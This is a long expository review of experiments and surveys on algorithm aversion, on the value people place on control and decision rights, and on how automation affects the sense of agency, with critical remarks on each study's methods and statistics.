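Other researchers have found much the same effect with other tasks. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and colleagues had 280 people predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and the model was off by about 80. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51 percent chose to use it, compared with 74 percent when they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes.

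Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 participants beat the model over their 20 predictions, and that 67 of them had seen its predictions. They infer that people who see a model's predictions can find and correct its shortcomings. Luck could explain the result equally well. About 165 people could both see and change the predictions, so roughly two in five of them beat the model. Someone who makes small random changes to a model's forecasts will beat it over 20 rounds a little less than half the time. People who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, so overall their changes seem to have made the predictions worse.

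In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 157 students in Wolfsburg forecast a share price over ten periods. The price averaged about €100 and depended on four published factors and a random one. When the model's forecasts were fixed, 44 percent of students chose to use it, compared with 69 percent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to €5. They changed the forecasts by €2.11 on average, which barely reduced accuracy. The adjusted forecasts were off by an average of €13.52, compared with €13.40 for the fixed ones and €18.28 for students who relied on themselves.

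Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use forecasts made by another person. In a supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues with 2,014 people, some could use a model's forecasts and others could use those of an earlier participant who was not an expert. Everyone was told that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Being allowed to adjust them by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who used the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who used the earlier participant's from 21 to 41 percent. Whether or not they could make adjustments, people were much more willing to rely on the model than on a person with the same stated error.

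Shares that start from different levels are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them to *d*, the measure that the meta-analyses use. If the odds are the share who take the forecasts divided by the share who don't, a standard conversion is

*d* = (√3/π) × ln(odds with an adjustable source / odds with a fixed one)

| Experiment | Limit as part of the typical error | Took fixed forecasts | Took adjustable forecasts | *d* |
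|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 57% | 32% | 76% | 1.05 |
| Study 2, limit of 10 | 57% | 47% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Study 2, limit of 2 | 11% | 47% | 68% | 0.48 |
| Supplement, model's forecasts | 29% | 46% | 69% | 0.53 |
| Supplement, human's forecasts | 29% | 21% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 63% | 51% | 74% | 0.55 |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 37% | 44% | 69% | 0.57 |

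Study 1 compared groups of only about 70 people, so its larger effect may be partly luck. The other effects are all near 0.5, whether the limit is a tenth of the typical error or more than half of it. In *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do small tasks for pay, but they only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control and warned of problems in reproducing it.

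### Control over how the model works

All of these people could change the model's output. Giving them control over the process instead would be more convenient for an employer, because they could not then make individual forecasts worse, but the evidence for it is weaker.

A third group of the Wolfsburg students could decide, once, how much weight the model gave to investor mood, one of the four published factors. In this group, 58 percent took the model, compared with 44 percent of those offered the fixed one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.144). Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. But their groups had only about 50 students each. The difference between the 69 percent who took the model with outcome control and the 58 percent who took it with process control could easily be due to chance too (p is about 0.25 on a simple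 test). The students also knew that mood affected the price less than the other three factors.

A larger repeat of the 2015 airline task, with 1,840 people in eight groups, produced a similar result. Some participants could choose which four of five facts the model would use. After ten rounds of feedback, they bet on the model about as often as people without that choice, 47 percent of whom did. However, their selection did not change the forecasts they saw in practice, so they had no sign that it made any difference.

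Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were less averse to the model when they could choose its training algorithm, the procedure that builds it from past data, but not when they could change its inputs. People who had both process control (such as choosing the algorithm) and outcome control (adjusting the forecasts) were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one. If the two kinds of control met separate needs, having both should have worked better.

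Perhaps choosing the model's inputs persuades few people because they cannot foresee how their choices will change the forecasts. Someone who raises a forecast from 62 to 64 knows exactly what she has changed. If she instead removes family income from the inputs, some students' forecasts rise and others fall, and she may never find out which.

Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) compared process control with supervision by somebody else in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*. Their 181 participants each played a team leader with a job to fill. They rated how well each of three applicants fitted the job, saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system, and gave a final rating. Everyone could ignore the recommendation. The researchers measured weight on advice in the same way as Logg and colleagues.

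People who received just the recommendation gave it an average weight of 6 percent. The weight was 30 percent among those who could set the system's priorities, such as work experience or communication skills. It was 25 percent when a colleague had supposedly used the AI to reach the recommendation, and 33 percent when an experienced colleague had supposedly checked it. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the check differed significantly from the plain recommendation. But the weights for the check and for setting priorities were 3 percentage points apart, so the experiment is not evidence that one works better than the other. The researchers had scripted the recommendations in advance, so the priority settings did not affect them, although participants learned this only afterwards.

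### Transparency and other substitutes for control

If people reject a model because they don't understand it, an explanation might do the work of control without letting anyone spoil the forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants how the bicycle model worked. It was an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each fact and sums them:

prediction = constant + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(time of day) + …

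Some participants saw a graph of each contribution, such as how predicted demand rises and falls over the day. Of those given a choice, 64 percent opted for the model after seeing the graphs and 60 percent did so without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average errors were somewhat smaller with the graphs (108.8 bikes against 115.9), but this could also be due to chance. The researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on errors of that size. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from transparency, but it does not rule out a small one.

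People also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them. A graph of how demand usually depends on temperature does little to help someone judge whether tonight's forecast is wrong, and explanations of individual forecasts might help more.

MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York company that owns several lifestyle brands. Employees who decided how many items to send to each shop received recommendations from either a model they could understand or one they could not, and they were more averse to the model they could understand. One plausible reason is that people who can follow a model's reasoning can also find something to disagree with.

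People will also use an algorithm more if they think that it improves. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people could take an algorithm's advice on financial or medical tasks. They used it more when it was labeled a learning algorithm, although the label gave them no control over it. The label had a larger effect once the accuracy of the advice had improved beyond a certain point. Participants in 2015 had thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and the label may work by weakening that belief.

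In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, on a scale comparable to *d*, and it was largest, at 0.55, for remedies that changed the circumstances in which people dealt with the algorithm. That figure is close to the effect of adjustability in the table above, but it is not an estimate of it. The examples they single out as promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, neither of which gives people a say in the decision.

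### Why a small say changes people's minds

People may want control for its own sake. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency first among the causes of algorithm aversion, and the flat response in Study 2 fits this well. If people want some part in the decision, a limit of 2 percentiles gives them one, even though it could hardly ever raise their bonus. But choosing a model's inputs also gives people a part in the decision, and it has persuaded few people, if any, to use the model, so they seem to want something more specific than taking part.

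Participants may instead expect to correct errors. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that what people dislike most is "the inability to intervene when they suspect that the algorithm has it wrong". People tend to think that an algorithm is better on average but too rigid to notice exceptions that a human would catch. This would explain why participants used much of the control they had, even though merely having it would have satisfied a wish to be in charge. It would also explain why a colleague's check may help, since users can expect it to reduce errors even though it gives them no control.

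A change of 2 percentiles can correct little of a forecast that is off by 17.5, which is a problem for this explanation. A small expected improvement might still be enough to persuade some people to use the model, since many in 2015 rated it about level with themselves. But a limit of 10 allows a much larger improvement than a limit of 2, so it should persuade more people, unless almost everyone persuaded by the larger improvement would also be persuaded by the smaller one. The supplementary experiment also shows that people want to adjust human forecasts just as much, so a belief that machines in particular are rigid cannot fully explain the preference. Dietvorst and colleagues think that participants expected both the model and the earlier participant to err.

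A third possibility is that people dislike all-or-nothing choices. With a fixed model, they had to use it for all 20 forecasts or none. In Study 3, most people picked the adjustable model although both extremes were also available. A dislike of extremes would apply equally to human forecasts, as the supplementary experiment found. The wording in Study 1 may have strengthened this dislike. The fixed option was to use "only" the model's estimates, while the adjustable option let people change them "if need be", which sounds like a much smaller commitment.

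But an adjustable model with a limit of 2 is in practice almost as extreme as a fixed model. Someone who chooses it to keep her own judgement still gives up nearly all of it. A dislike of extremes can therefore explain the result only if people respond to how the options sound and pay little attention to what they allow.

A mixture of the three explanations fits most of these results. People want to be able to step in when a particular forecast looks wrong, and they don't work out how much stepping in can achieve. The size of the limit would then hardly matter, and choosing inputs would be a poor substitute, because people make that choice before they see the forecast. This is still a guess, since none of these experiments was designed to separate the explanations. One that was could offer people a fixed average of their own forecast and the model's, which avoids the extremes but leaves no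 chance to step in. Another could test whether people give up money for a say that they know cannot improve the result.

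## What people say about control and what they pay for it

Economists have measured how much money people give up to make a decision themselves. This is difficult because a right to decide usually has a practical use. A manager may keep a decision only because she expects to make it better than her deputy would. The instrumental value of a decision right is what its holder expects to gain from better results. Its intrinsic value is what she would still pay for it if the results were equally good either way.

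### Separating a right from its results

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value control for its own sake, separately from its value in getting them a better outcome. They paired participants as a principal and an agent. The principal started with the right to run a project, and whoever ran it chose between two versions and decided how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely, but the person running the project bore its cost.

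The principal first chooses which version of the project she would run herself and how much effort she would put in. Her choice amounts to a lottery with a known chance of a known payoff. She then states the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand the project over. The agent chooses his effort without seeing her minimum. His decision counts if he reaches it, and otherwise hers does. At exactly her minimum, she should therefore be indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over.

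In a later part of the experiment, the researchers turn the two sides of that indifference into plain gambles, with nobody deciding anything. For each gamble they find the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the principal values as much as the gamble. Then

intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of handing over − certainty equivalent of keeping

If the principal had cared only about results, she would value the two gambles equally. Suppose she values the gamble from handing over at 117 points and the one from keeping at 100. She had treated them as equal when keeping also gave her the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 17 points to her. In the actual experiment, the gamble from handing over was worth 16.7 percent more on average, and a large majority of participants valued the right for its own sake.

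Attitudes to risk cannot easily explain the gap, because the same person values both gambles. Doubts about how hard the agent will work cannot explain it either, because the minimum settles that. The agent never saw the minimum, so it could not affect his effort. The method assumes that principals understood this, because a principal who set a high minimum to make the agent work harder would produce the same gap.

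### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) found a similar price in a simpler experiment, where people could bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. The control premium is the expected money someone gives up to keep control of her own payoff. On average, it was 8 to 15 percent of what participants could expect to earn from the bets.

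The 2012 working paper describes an experiment with 108 participants at the University of Delaware, most of them students. In the main version, each participant saw her own ten logic questions and an anonymous partner's ten questions for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She then made ten choices between winning $20 if she later got one of her questions right and winning $20 if her partner got one of his right. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions, so she could not revise her estimates.

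Both bets paid $20 or nothing, so someone who cared only about money should have picked the one she thought was more likely to pay, however she felt about risk.

The result depends on honest estimates, so the researchers gave participants a financial incentive to report their chances accurately. For a randomly chosen question, a computer drew a random probability. If the participant's estimate was higher than the draw, she won $20 for a correct answer to the question. If it was lower, she got a lottery with the drawn chance of paying $20. Someone who overstated her chances would sometimes have to rely on the question when the lottery was better. People who dislike leaving their payoff to a lottery might still overstate their chances, but that would make the measured premium too small.

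Suppose a participant thinks she has a 50 percent chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 58 percent chance of answering his. A bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10.00, and a bet on him is worth 0.58 × $20 = $11.60. If she bets on herself, she gives up $1.60, or about 14 percent of the better bet's value, so control must be worth at least that much to her.

One choice gives only a lower limit on her premium, in this case $1.60. Suppose she later has a 50 percent chance of winning if she bets on herself and a 64 percent chance if she bets on her partner, and she bets on her partner. Keeping control would have cost her $2.80, so her premium is between $1.60 and $2.80. The researchers would put it at the midpoint, $2.20.

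She may also be wrong about her chances. If her true chance on the first question is 42 percent, she actually gives up $3.20. She knowingly gives up half of that for control and loses the other half through overconfidence. Her bet alone would not reveal how much she lost for each reason, which is why the estimates matter.

In Delaware, participants bet on themselves more often than would have maximized their earnings, mostly because they were overconfident. People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Participants would have done so in 56.3 percent of choices if they had followed their own estimates, and they actually did so in 59.9 percent. The published paper reports a larger gap, 64.9 percent against 56.4. In the working paper, 64.9 percent is the share among 22 people who saw the questions while choosing and never estimated any odds. Owens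 and colleagues suspect that people may be embarrassed to give up money when their own estimates are on the screen, which would narrow the gap. But calculating the larger gap requires assuming that those 22 people had much the same beliefs as everyone else.

Most participants paid little or nothing. The researchers could work out a consistent price for control for 69 people. When they counted someone as paying only if that person had knowingly taken the worse bet at least once, 18 people had a positive premium, 6 had a negative one, and 45 had none, for an average of $0.62. Taking midpoints for everyone raised the average to $1.19. The 18 who paid were willing to give up about $3 each.

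People with no premium still tended to prefer control. Of these 45 people, 26 faced at least one choice between bets they thought equally likely to pay, and 19 of those always bet on themselves. Most people seem to want control when it is free, and a minority will pay for it. Hardly anyone pays a high price, since participants almost always bet on their partner when his chance was more than 20 percentage points better.

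To test whether people bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger, the researchers gave some participants the partner's own estimate. Others also got the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the partner's question correctly. With more information, the average individual premium if anything rose, from 4 percentage points to nearly 8. In the pooled choices, the overall lean towards oneself almost vanished in the best-informed group, but a few people who kept betting on their partners account for much of that.

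### Paying to keep a decision from a machine

A person was the delegate in both of these experiments. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), the delegates were computer algorithms, and participants were told this. The 50 participants, in London, first chose one of two shapes in each of 120 rounds. In half of the rounds a correct choice won £10, and in the other half an incorrect one lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so everybody was right half the time.

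In the next 120 rounds, participants could let an "artificial advisor" choose. The screen showed its success rate and its fee, which changed every round. An advisor that was right 80 percent of the time and charged nothing was worth £8 in a winning round, compared with £5 for guessing. The researchers set the rates and fees so that delegating was the better option exactly half the time.

Participants delegated in only 29 percent of rounds. When the adviser was the better option, they kept the choice themselves 47 percent of the time in rounds where they could win money and 48 percent in rounds where they could lose it. When guessing was better, they delegated only about 5 percent of the time. This imbalance, which economists call under-delegation, cost participants an average of £0.71 a round when they could win money and £0.68 when they could lose it.

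Participants never saw an adviser fail, so the loss of faith after an error that Dietvorst and colleagues found cannot explain the pattern. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants to estimate their own accuracy, and conclude that overconfidence cannot explain it either. They think participants knew they were giving up money.

That conclusion is less secure than the one from Delaware, because participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate but estimated their accuracy only once, at the end. Someone who thought she was right half the time overall could still have had a strong hunch about one pair and kept that choice because she expected to win. Owens and colleagues hid the questions to rule this out.

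The Wolfsburg students who predicted share prices paid a comparable amount. Each guess cost them an expected 10 cents, or 29 percent of what delegating was worth, and at the end they were still guessing about half the time. Some may have believed they could guess better than the odds implied, so they knowingly paid at most 10 cents per guess.

It isn't clear that people value control in the same way when they stand to lose. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no difference between winning and losing rounds. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues found that having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but didn't change their satisfaction with losses. Both results can be right, because someone may insist on choosing and then take no comfort from having chosen. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found that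 the intrinsic value of a decision right varies with the stakes, the risk, and whether people face gains or losses, so a single percentage is unlikely to hold for every decision.

### Is the price higher when the delegate is a machine?

London participants kept more decisions than Delaware participants, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that the machine was the reason. A fair test would vary both control and the kind of delegate in one experiment. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) came close in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, with three experiments in Britain. Their abstract gives 841 participants, though the three samples add up to 631.

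Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers randomly assigned whether each one gave advice and left the final say to the participant (control) or acted without asking (no control). They also randomly assigned whether each one offered better or worse results.

In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected return of 3 or 21 percent. In the second, they had a real pound to invest at the same expected returns. In the third, they imagined a dating service whose matches were 75 or 95 percent accurate. The table shows how much of the variation in people's ratings each feature explained.

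| Experiment | People | Algorithm's results | Algorithm offers control | Expert's results | Expert offers control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 25.5% | 1.4% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Real investment of £1 | 210 | 24.8% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Imagined dating | 210 | 10.1% | 14.8% | 7.5% | 13.3% |

With real money, neither effect of control was statistically significant. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy.

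The average ratings give a rough estimate of how much control is worth in terms of results. In the dating experiment, raising the algorithm's accuracy by 20 percentage points moved the average rating 1.30 points in its favour, and giving the user the final say moved it 1.70. If the effect of accuracy is linear, the final say was worth about as much as 26 percentage points of accuracy. The same calculation for the human expert gives 28. In the imagined investment, control was worth about 4 percentage points of return from the algorithm and 6 from the expert. Because people were rating imagined options, these estimates are much weaker evidence than money that somebody actually gave up.

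People wanted control over the expert about as much as they wanted it over the algorithm. This is the best available evidence on whether people value control more when a machine makes the decision, and it suggests that they don't. A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues agrees: the right to adjust forecasts raised the appeal of a model and of a human forecaster by the same amount. Some people did prefer a human for reasons unrelated to control, since people in the dating experiment leaned towards the expert when the expert and the algorithm offered equal control.

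Schaap and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that agency doesn't matter when the stakes are real, but the experiment is too weak a test to show that. The two returns differed by 18 pence. If people would pay 8 to 15 percent for control, as in Delaware, they would pay 8 to 15 pence to keep control of a pound, so they should still have chosen the better return. Control should have changed their choice only when the returns were equal. The control on offer was also of little use, since it let people press a button to cancel an investment they expected to make money. Someone could reasonably have no use for that button and still want a say over her pension.

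The difference between the investments and the dating service probably has more to do with what people know. Everyone agrees that 21 percent is better than 3, but a person can't know from a claim that a match is "95 percent accurate" whether she will like him, and she can judge that herself. Part of the 26 points is therefore likely to be instrumental, meaning that she keeps the final say because she expects to use it well, as would a clinician who had seen Professor Glotz's plaster cast.

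These prices suggest that most people might let an open guardian make their decisions about money if it improved their results enough. This inference is shaky because participants gave up one choice at a time, and none had to put a price on losing all their choices at once. A person may value her last few decisions far more than the first few she gives up. The experiments with adjustable forecasts hint at this, since people cared a good deal about having some control over the forecast but little about how much.

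### What people tell pollsters

Surveys ask people about control without asking what they would give up for it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. In these surveys, 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of the experts said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The experts, who know the technology well, said they would like more control over how it was used about as often as the public did (57 percent and 55 percent).

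When Pew asked Americans again in June 2025, for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, about six in ten wanted more control. Most welcomed AI for some purposes and rejected it for others. Roughly three-quarters thought it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, while about two-thirds thought it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. This resembles the contrast between investing and dating in the British experiments.

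IE University in Spain has asked Europeans about the use of AI in government in its *European Tech Insights* surveys. In 2019, about a quarter of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries, including the United States and China. It asked how they would feel about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain and 59 percent in Italy, while 69 percent of British respondents were against.

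The two surveys used different questions, so support didn't necessarily double in two years. The 2019 question was about letting AI make important decisions, while the 2021 question was about giving AI some seats in a parliament where humans might still hold the rest. The 2021 proposal would also remove some politicians, which many people would like whatever replaced them. Dutch respondents were the keenest on AI decisions in 2019, but in 2021 a majority of Dutch respondents opposed giving an AI seats. Opinions that change this much with the wording are probably not very settled. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so respondents had little experience of conversational AI.

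### Wishes and prices compared

Surveys and experiments both show that many people want more control than they have, and that this depends on the subject. They seem to differ on how strongly people want it. More than half of Americans say they want more control over AI, but only about a quarter of the Delaware participants clearly paid for control, and the investors with a real pound seemed not to care. The bets with equal odds explain much of this difference, because most people take control when it costs nothing, as it does in a survey question. The share of people who want more control is therefore a poor guide to the share who would accept worse medical care or a lower income to get it.

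The conflict is sharper over government, where people say they are willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament, yet they keep about seven in ten of their own guesses about meaningless shapes. The two choices involve giving up different things. A participant who delegates a guess loses a decision that was hers alone. A voter has almost no chance of changing a law by herself, so she may feel that she loses little if a machine replaces a politician who was already deciding for her. On this reading, support for AI in government reflects how little control people feel they have over politicians more than how readily they would give up control of their own lives.

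A hypothetical question is weak evidence about living under an AI government for other reasons too. Respondents have to imagine the AI, and one may picture a tireless civil servant while another pictures surveillance. They aren't told whether voters could remove it or, unlike the London participants, how often it is right. Their answers also have no consequences for them. The effect of control on imagined investments was small, and it became undetectable when people had a real pound at stake, so answers about imagined choices can be misleading even when the scenario is simple and the sums are tiny.

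Surveys are also too brief to show how people would adjust to losing control. A respondent answers in a few seconds and then goes on making her own decisions. Someone who lived under a guardian would find out over years what she could no longer decide, and she might come to resent it or stop noticing. The priced experiments share this weakness, since the longest took an afternoon at most. They show what people will give up to make one more choice, which is some evidence that control has a value of its own, but they can't show how people would feel once the choices were gone, or whether a small remaining say would still feel like control.

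## Laboratory measures of the sense of agency under automation

Psychologists have studied how much of a task a machine can take over before people stop feeling that they are doing it themselves. In a typical experiment, a participant steers a dot or a simulated aircraft with varying amounts of help from a computer. Researchers then ask her to rate her sense of agency, or they measure it through intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect.

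### Ratings and intentional binding

Ratings are the simpler measure. After each trial, the participant rates how much control she felt she had over the dot, often on a scale from 1 to 7. But to do this she has to think back over what she did. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) also warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several kinds of trial tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

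Intentional binding avoids the direct question. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, gave the effect its name after an experiment with nine people, who watched a clock hand go round a screen once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In another, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it began. These blocks provided baselines. In two further blocks, each key press caused a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, and people reported the time of either the press or the tone. If a shift is the change in an event's perceived time from its baseline, with later counted as positive, then

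binding = shift of the action − shift of the tone

The key press seemed to come 15 ms later than in the baseline and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the perceived gap between them shrank by 15 + 46 = 61 ms.

The researchers then tested unintended movements by using a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement to make the person's hand twitch. The tone followed as before. The twitch seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived gap grew by 58 ms. A pulse elsewhere on the head, which clicked but caused no movement, had almost no effect. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain binds actions to their effects only when the person intends the action.

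These shifts are small compared with the noise. A person's judgements of when the tone began varied by about 70 ms from trial to trial, so researchers need many trials to find an effect. Binding also weakens quickly as the delay grows. In a second experiment, the tone seemed 97 ms early when it always came 250 ms after the key press, but only 11 ms early when it came after 650 ms. Many later experiments drop the clock and ask people to estimate the time between the key press and the tone.

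### Prediction and inference

The comparator model explains the sense of agency by prediction. When someone moves her hand, her brain predicts what she is about to see and feel. If the result matches the prediction, she feels that she caused it, and if it doesn't, the feeling weakens. The same mechanism may explain why people can't tickle themselves, since the predicted touch would cancel part of the real one. Wen and colleagues think the model explains control of one's own body well but usually can't account for control of outside events.

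A rival view is that people infer afterwards whether they were in control, from whatever evidence they have. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them extended and moved his or her own arms. If people heard an instruction before each movement, they reported some control over the helper's hands, although they had made no movement whose result they could predict.

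Success can also change the sense of agency after the action is over. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The square's colour when the dot arrived determined whether the trial counted as a success. The steering was almost identical in successes and failures, but people felt more in control after a success.

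Many researchers now combine the two views and think that people weigh each kind of evidence by how reliable it is. A simple version is

felt control = *w* × (match between prediction and result) + (1 − *w*) × (other evidence, such as success)

where *w* is larger when people can compare prediction and result more precisely. Someone who presses a key and hears a tone can make this comparison easily, while someone steering a slow boat can't. On this account, help from a machine has two opposite effects. It makes the result differ from what the person's own actions would have produced, which lowers felt control, but it also makes her more successful, which raises it.

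### An autopilot that takes over step by step

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which automation lowered participants' sense of control. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The computer took over these steps one at a time.

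| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. At the fourth level they had no button to press, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound that marked the computer's command. After the nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

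The delay seemed longer to participants, and their ratings fell, with every step the computer took over. The first three levels are the most informative because participants pressed the same button in all three. Binding still weakened across these levels, so it seems to depend partly on what people do before they act.

The third level resembles a common proposal for retaining human control, in which a machine decides but nothing happens until a person approves. Participants felt they had caused more at this level than when they only watched, but less than when they also set the heading. They could have not pressed the button, but they had little reason to refuse because their task was to avoid the other aircraft.

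Berberian and colleagues also report an average correlation of −0.84 between the estimated delay and the rating. This is weaker support for binding than its size suggests, because each correlation uses only four points, one for each level, and any two quantities that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly. The effects of delay are also hard to explain. Haggard and colleagues found little binding at 650 ms, while Berberian and colleagues found that automation had no reliable effect at 750 ms and a strong effect at the two longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay for binding depends on the task, but the two experiments may also have measured different things.

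A small amount of help may not reduce the sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. People knew that the amount of help varied. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high levels of help.

### Help that makes people feel more in control

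Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect in their 2015 experiment. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as fast as possible, using one key to turn left and another to turn right. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. It ignored 32 percent of all key presses at the shortest delay and 50 percent at the longest.

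The students had less control with this help, but at the two longer delays they felt they had more. Only one noticed that the computer was ignoring many of the commands. At the shortest delay, the help did not change how much control they felt. Wen and colleagues suggest that people can compare each key press with its result when the delay is that short, so they rely less on success to judge their control. But the help also barely improved performance at that delay, so the students had little extra success to take credit for.

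Good performance did not fully make up for the effect of a longer delay on students' sense of control. Students did at least about as well with help at a 400 ms delay as they did without help at 100 ms, but they felt less in control.

The researchers had not told these students about the help. In *Sense of agency in continuous action*, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) told people about the help, and it still raised their feeling of control, according to a 2019 review by Wen and colleagues. This matters for an open guardian, since people would know it was helping them. It suggests that people can take some credit for a success they know they share with a machine.

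But people may feel less in control when they notice the help. Wen and colleagues also describe a driving simulator that took over the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers felt less in control than when they drove by themselves, probably because they could easily tell when it stepped in. In another experiment, operators of a remote-controlled construction machine felt about as much control as usual when the system blended their movements with an ideal path. They felt much less when it moved the machine towards the goal instead.

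### How small a share still feels like control

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the computer's share of control from none to all of it. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar. The bar moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. If *L* is the computer's share, then

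cursor on screen = (1 − *L*) × position set by the joystick + *L* × centre of the bar

Suppose a participant's own steering would put the cursor 100 pixels off centre. With 33 percent automation it appears 67 pixels off, with 90 percent it appears 10 pixels off, and with full automation it appears at the centre whatever she does. The researchers also included negative values of *L*, which made errors larger, so at −66 percent the same cursor appears 166 pixels off.

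With the adjustable forecasts in earlier sections, people could change the machine's output freely up to a limit *k*. Here, every movement has some effect, but the computer reduces it.

Each trial lasted 16.6 seconds. The cursor was invisible for the first 5 seconds so that participants would not see the computer move it before they started steering. They then steered for 11.6 seconds with the cursor in view and rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7. If they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, the cursor disappeared. The researchers did not tell participants that the computer was moving the cursor, and everyone had practised with full manual control.

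| Experiment | Computer's share | Felt control compared with manual | Rated performance compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −66% | Lower | Lower |
| 1 | −33% | No reliable difference | Lower |
| 1 | 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 1 | 66% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 1 | 100% | Lower | Higher |
| 2 | 80%, 85% and 90% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| 2 | 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 2 | 100% | Lower | Higher |

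So people could lose nine tenths of their control without reliably feeling less in control. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain the sense of agency. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people cared little whether they could adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles or 10.

Control may have felt different even where the second experiment found no reliable difference. Felt control at 80, 85 and 90 percent automation differed from the manual level by 0.26 to 0.33 standard deviations, and a sample of 30 people would often miss a real difference of that size. Felt control dropped more clearly between 90 and 95 percent, by 0.74 standard deviations, though people at 95 percent still felt more in control than with full automation. The experiment therefore supports a threshold somewhere above 90 percent for this task, but it doesn't show that felt control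 stays constant up to that point.

People still felt some control when they had none. Under full automation, when the joystick did nothing, they rated their control about as high as when the joystick moved the cursor but the computer made their errors 66 percent larger. Success seems to have made up for much of the difference in actual control.

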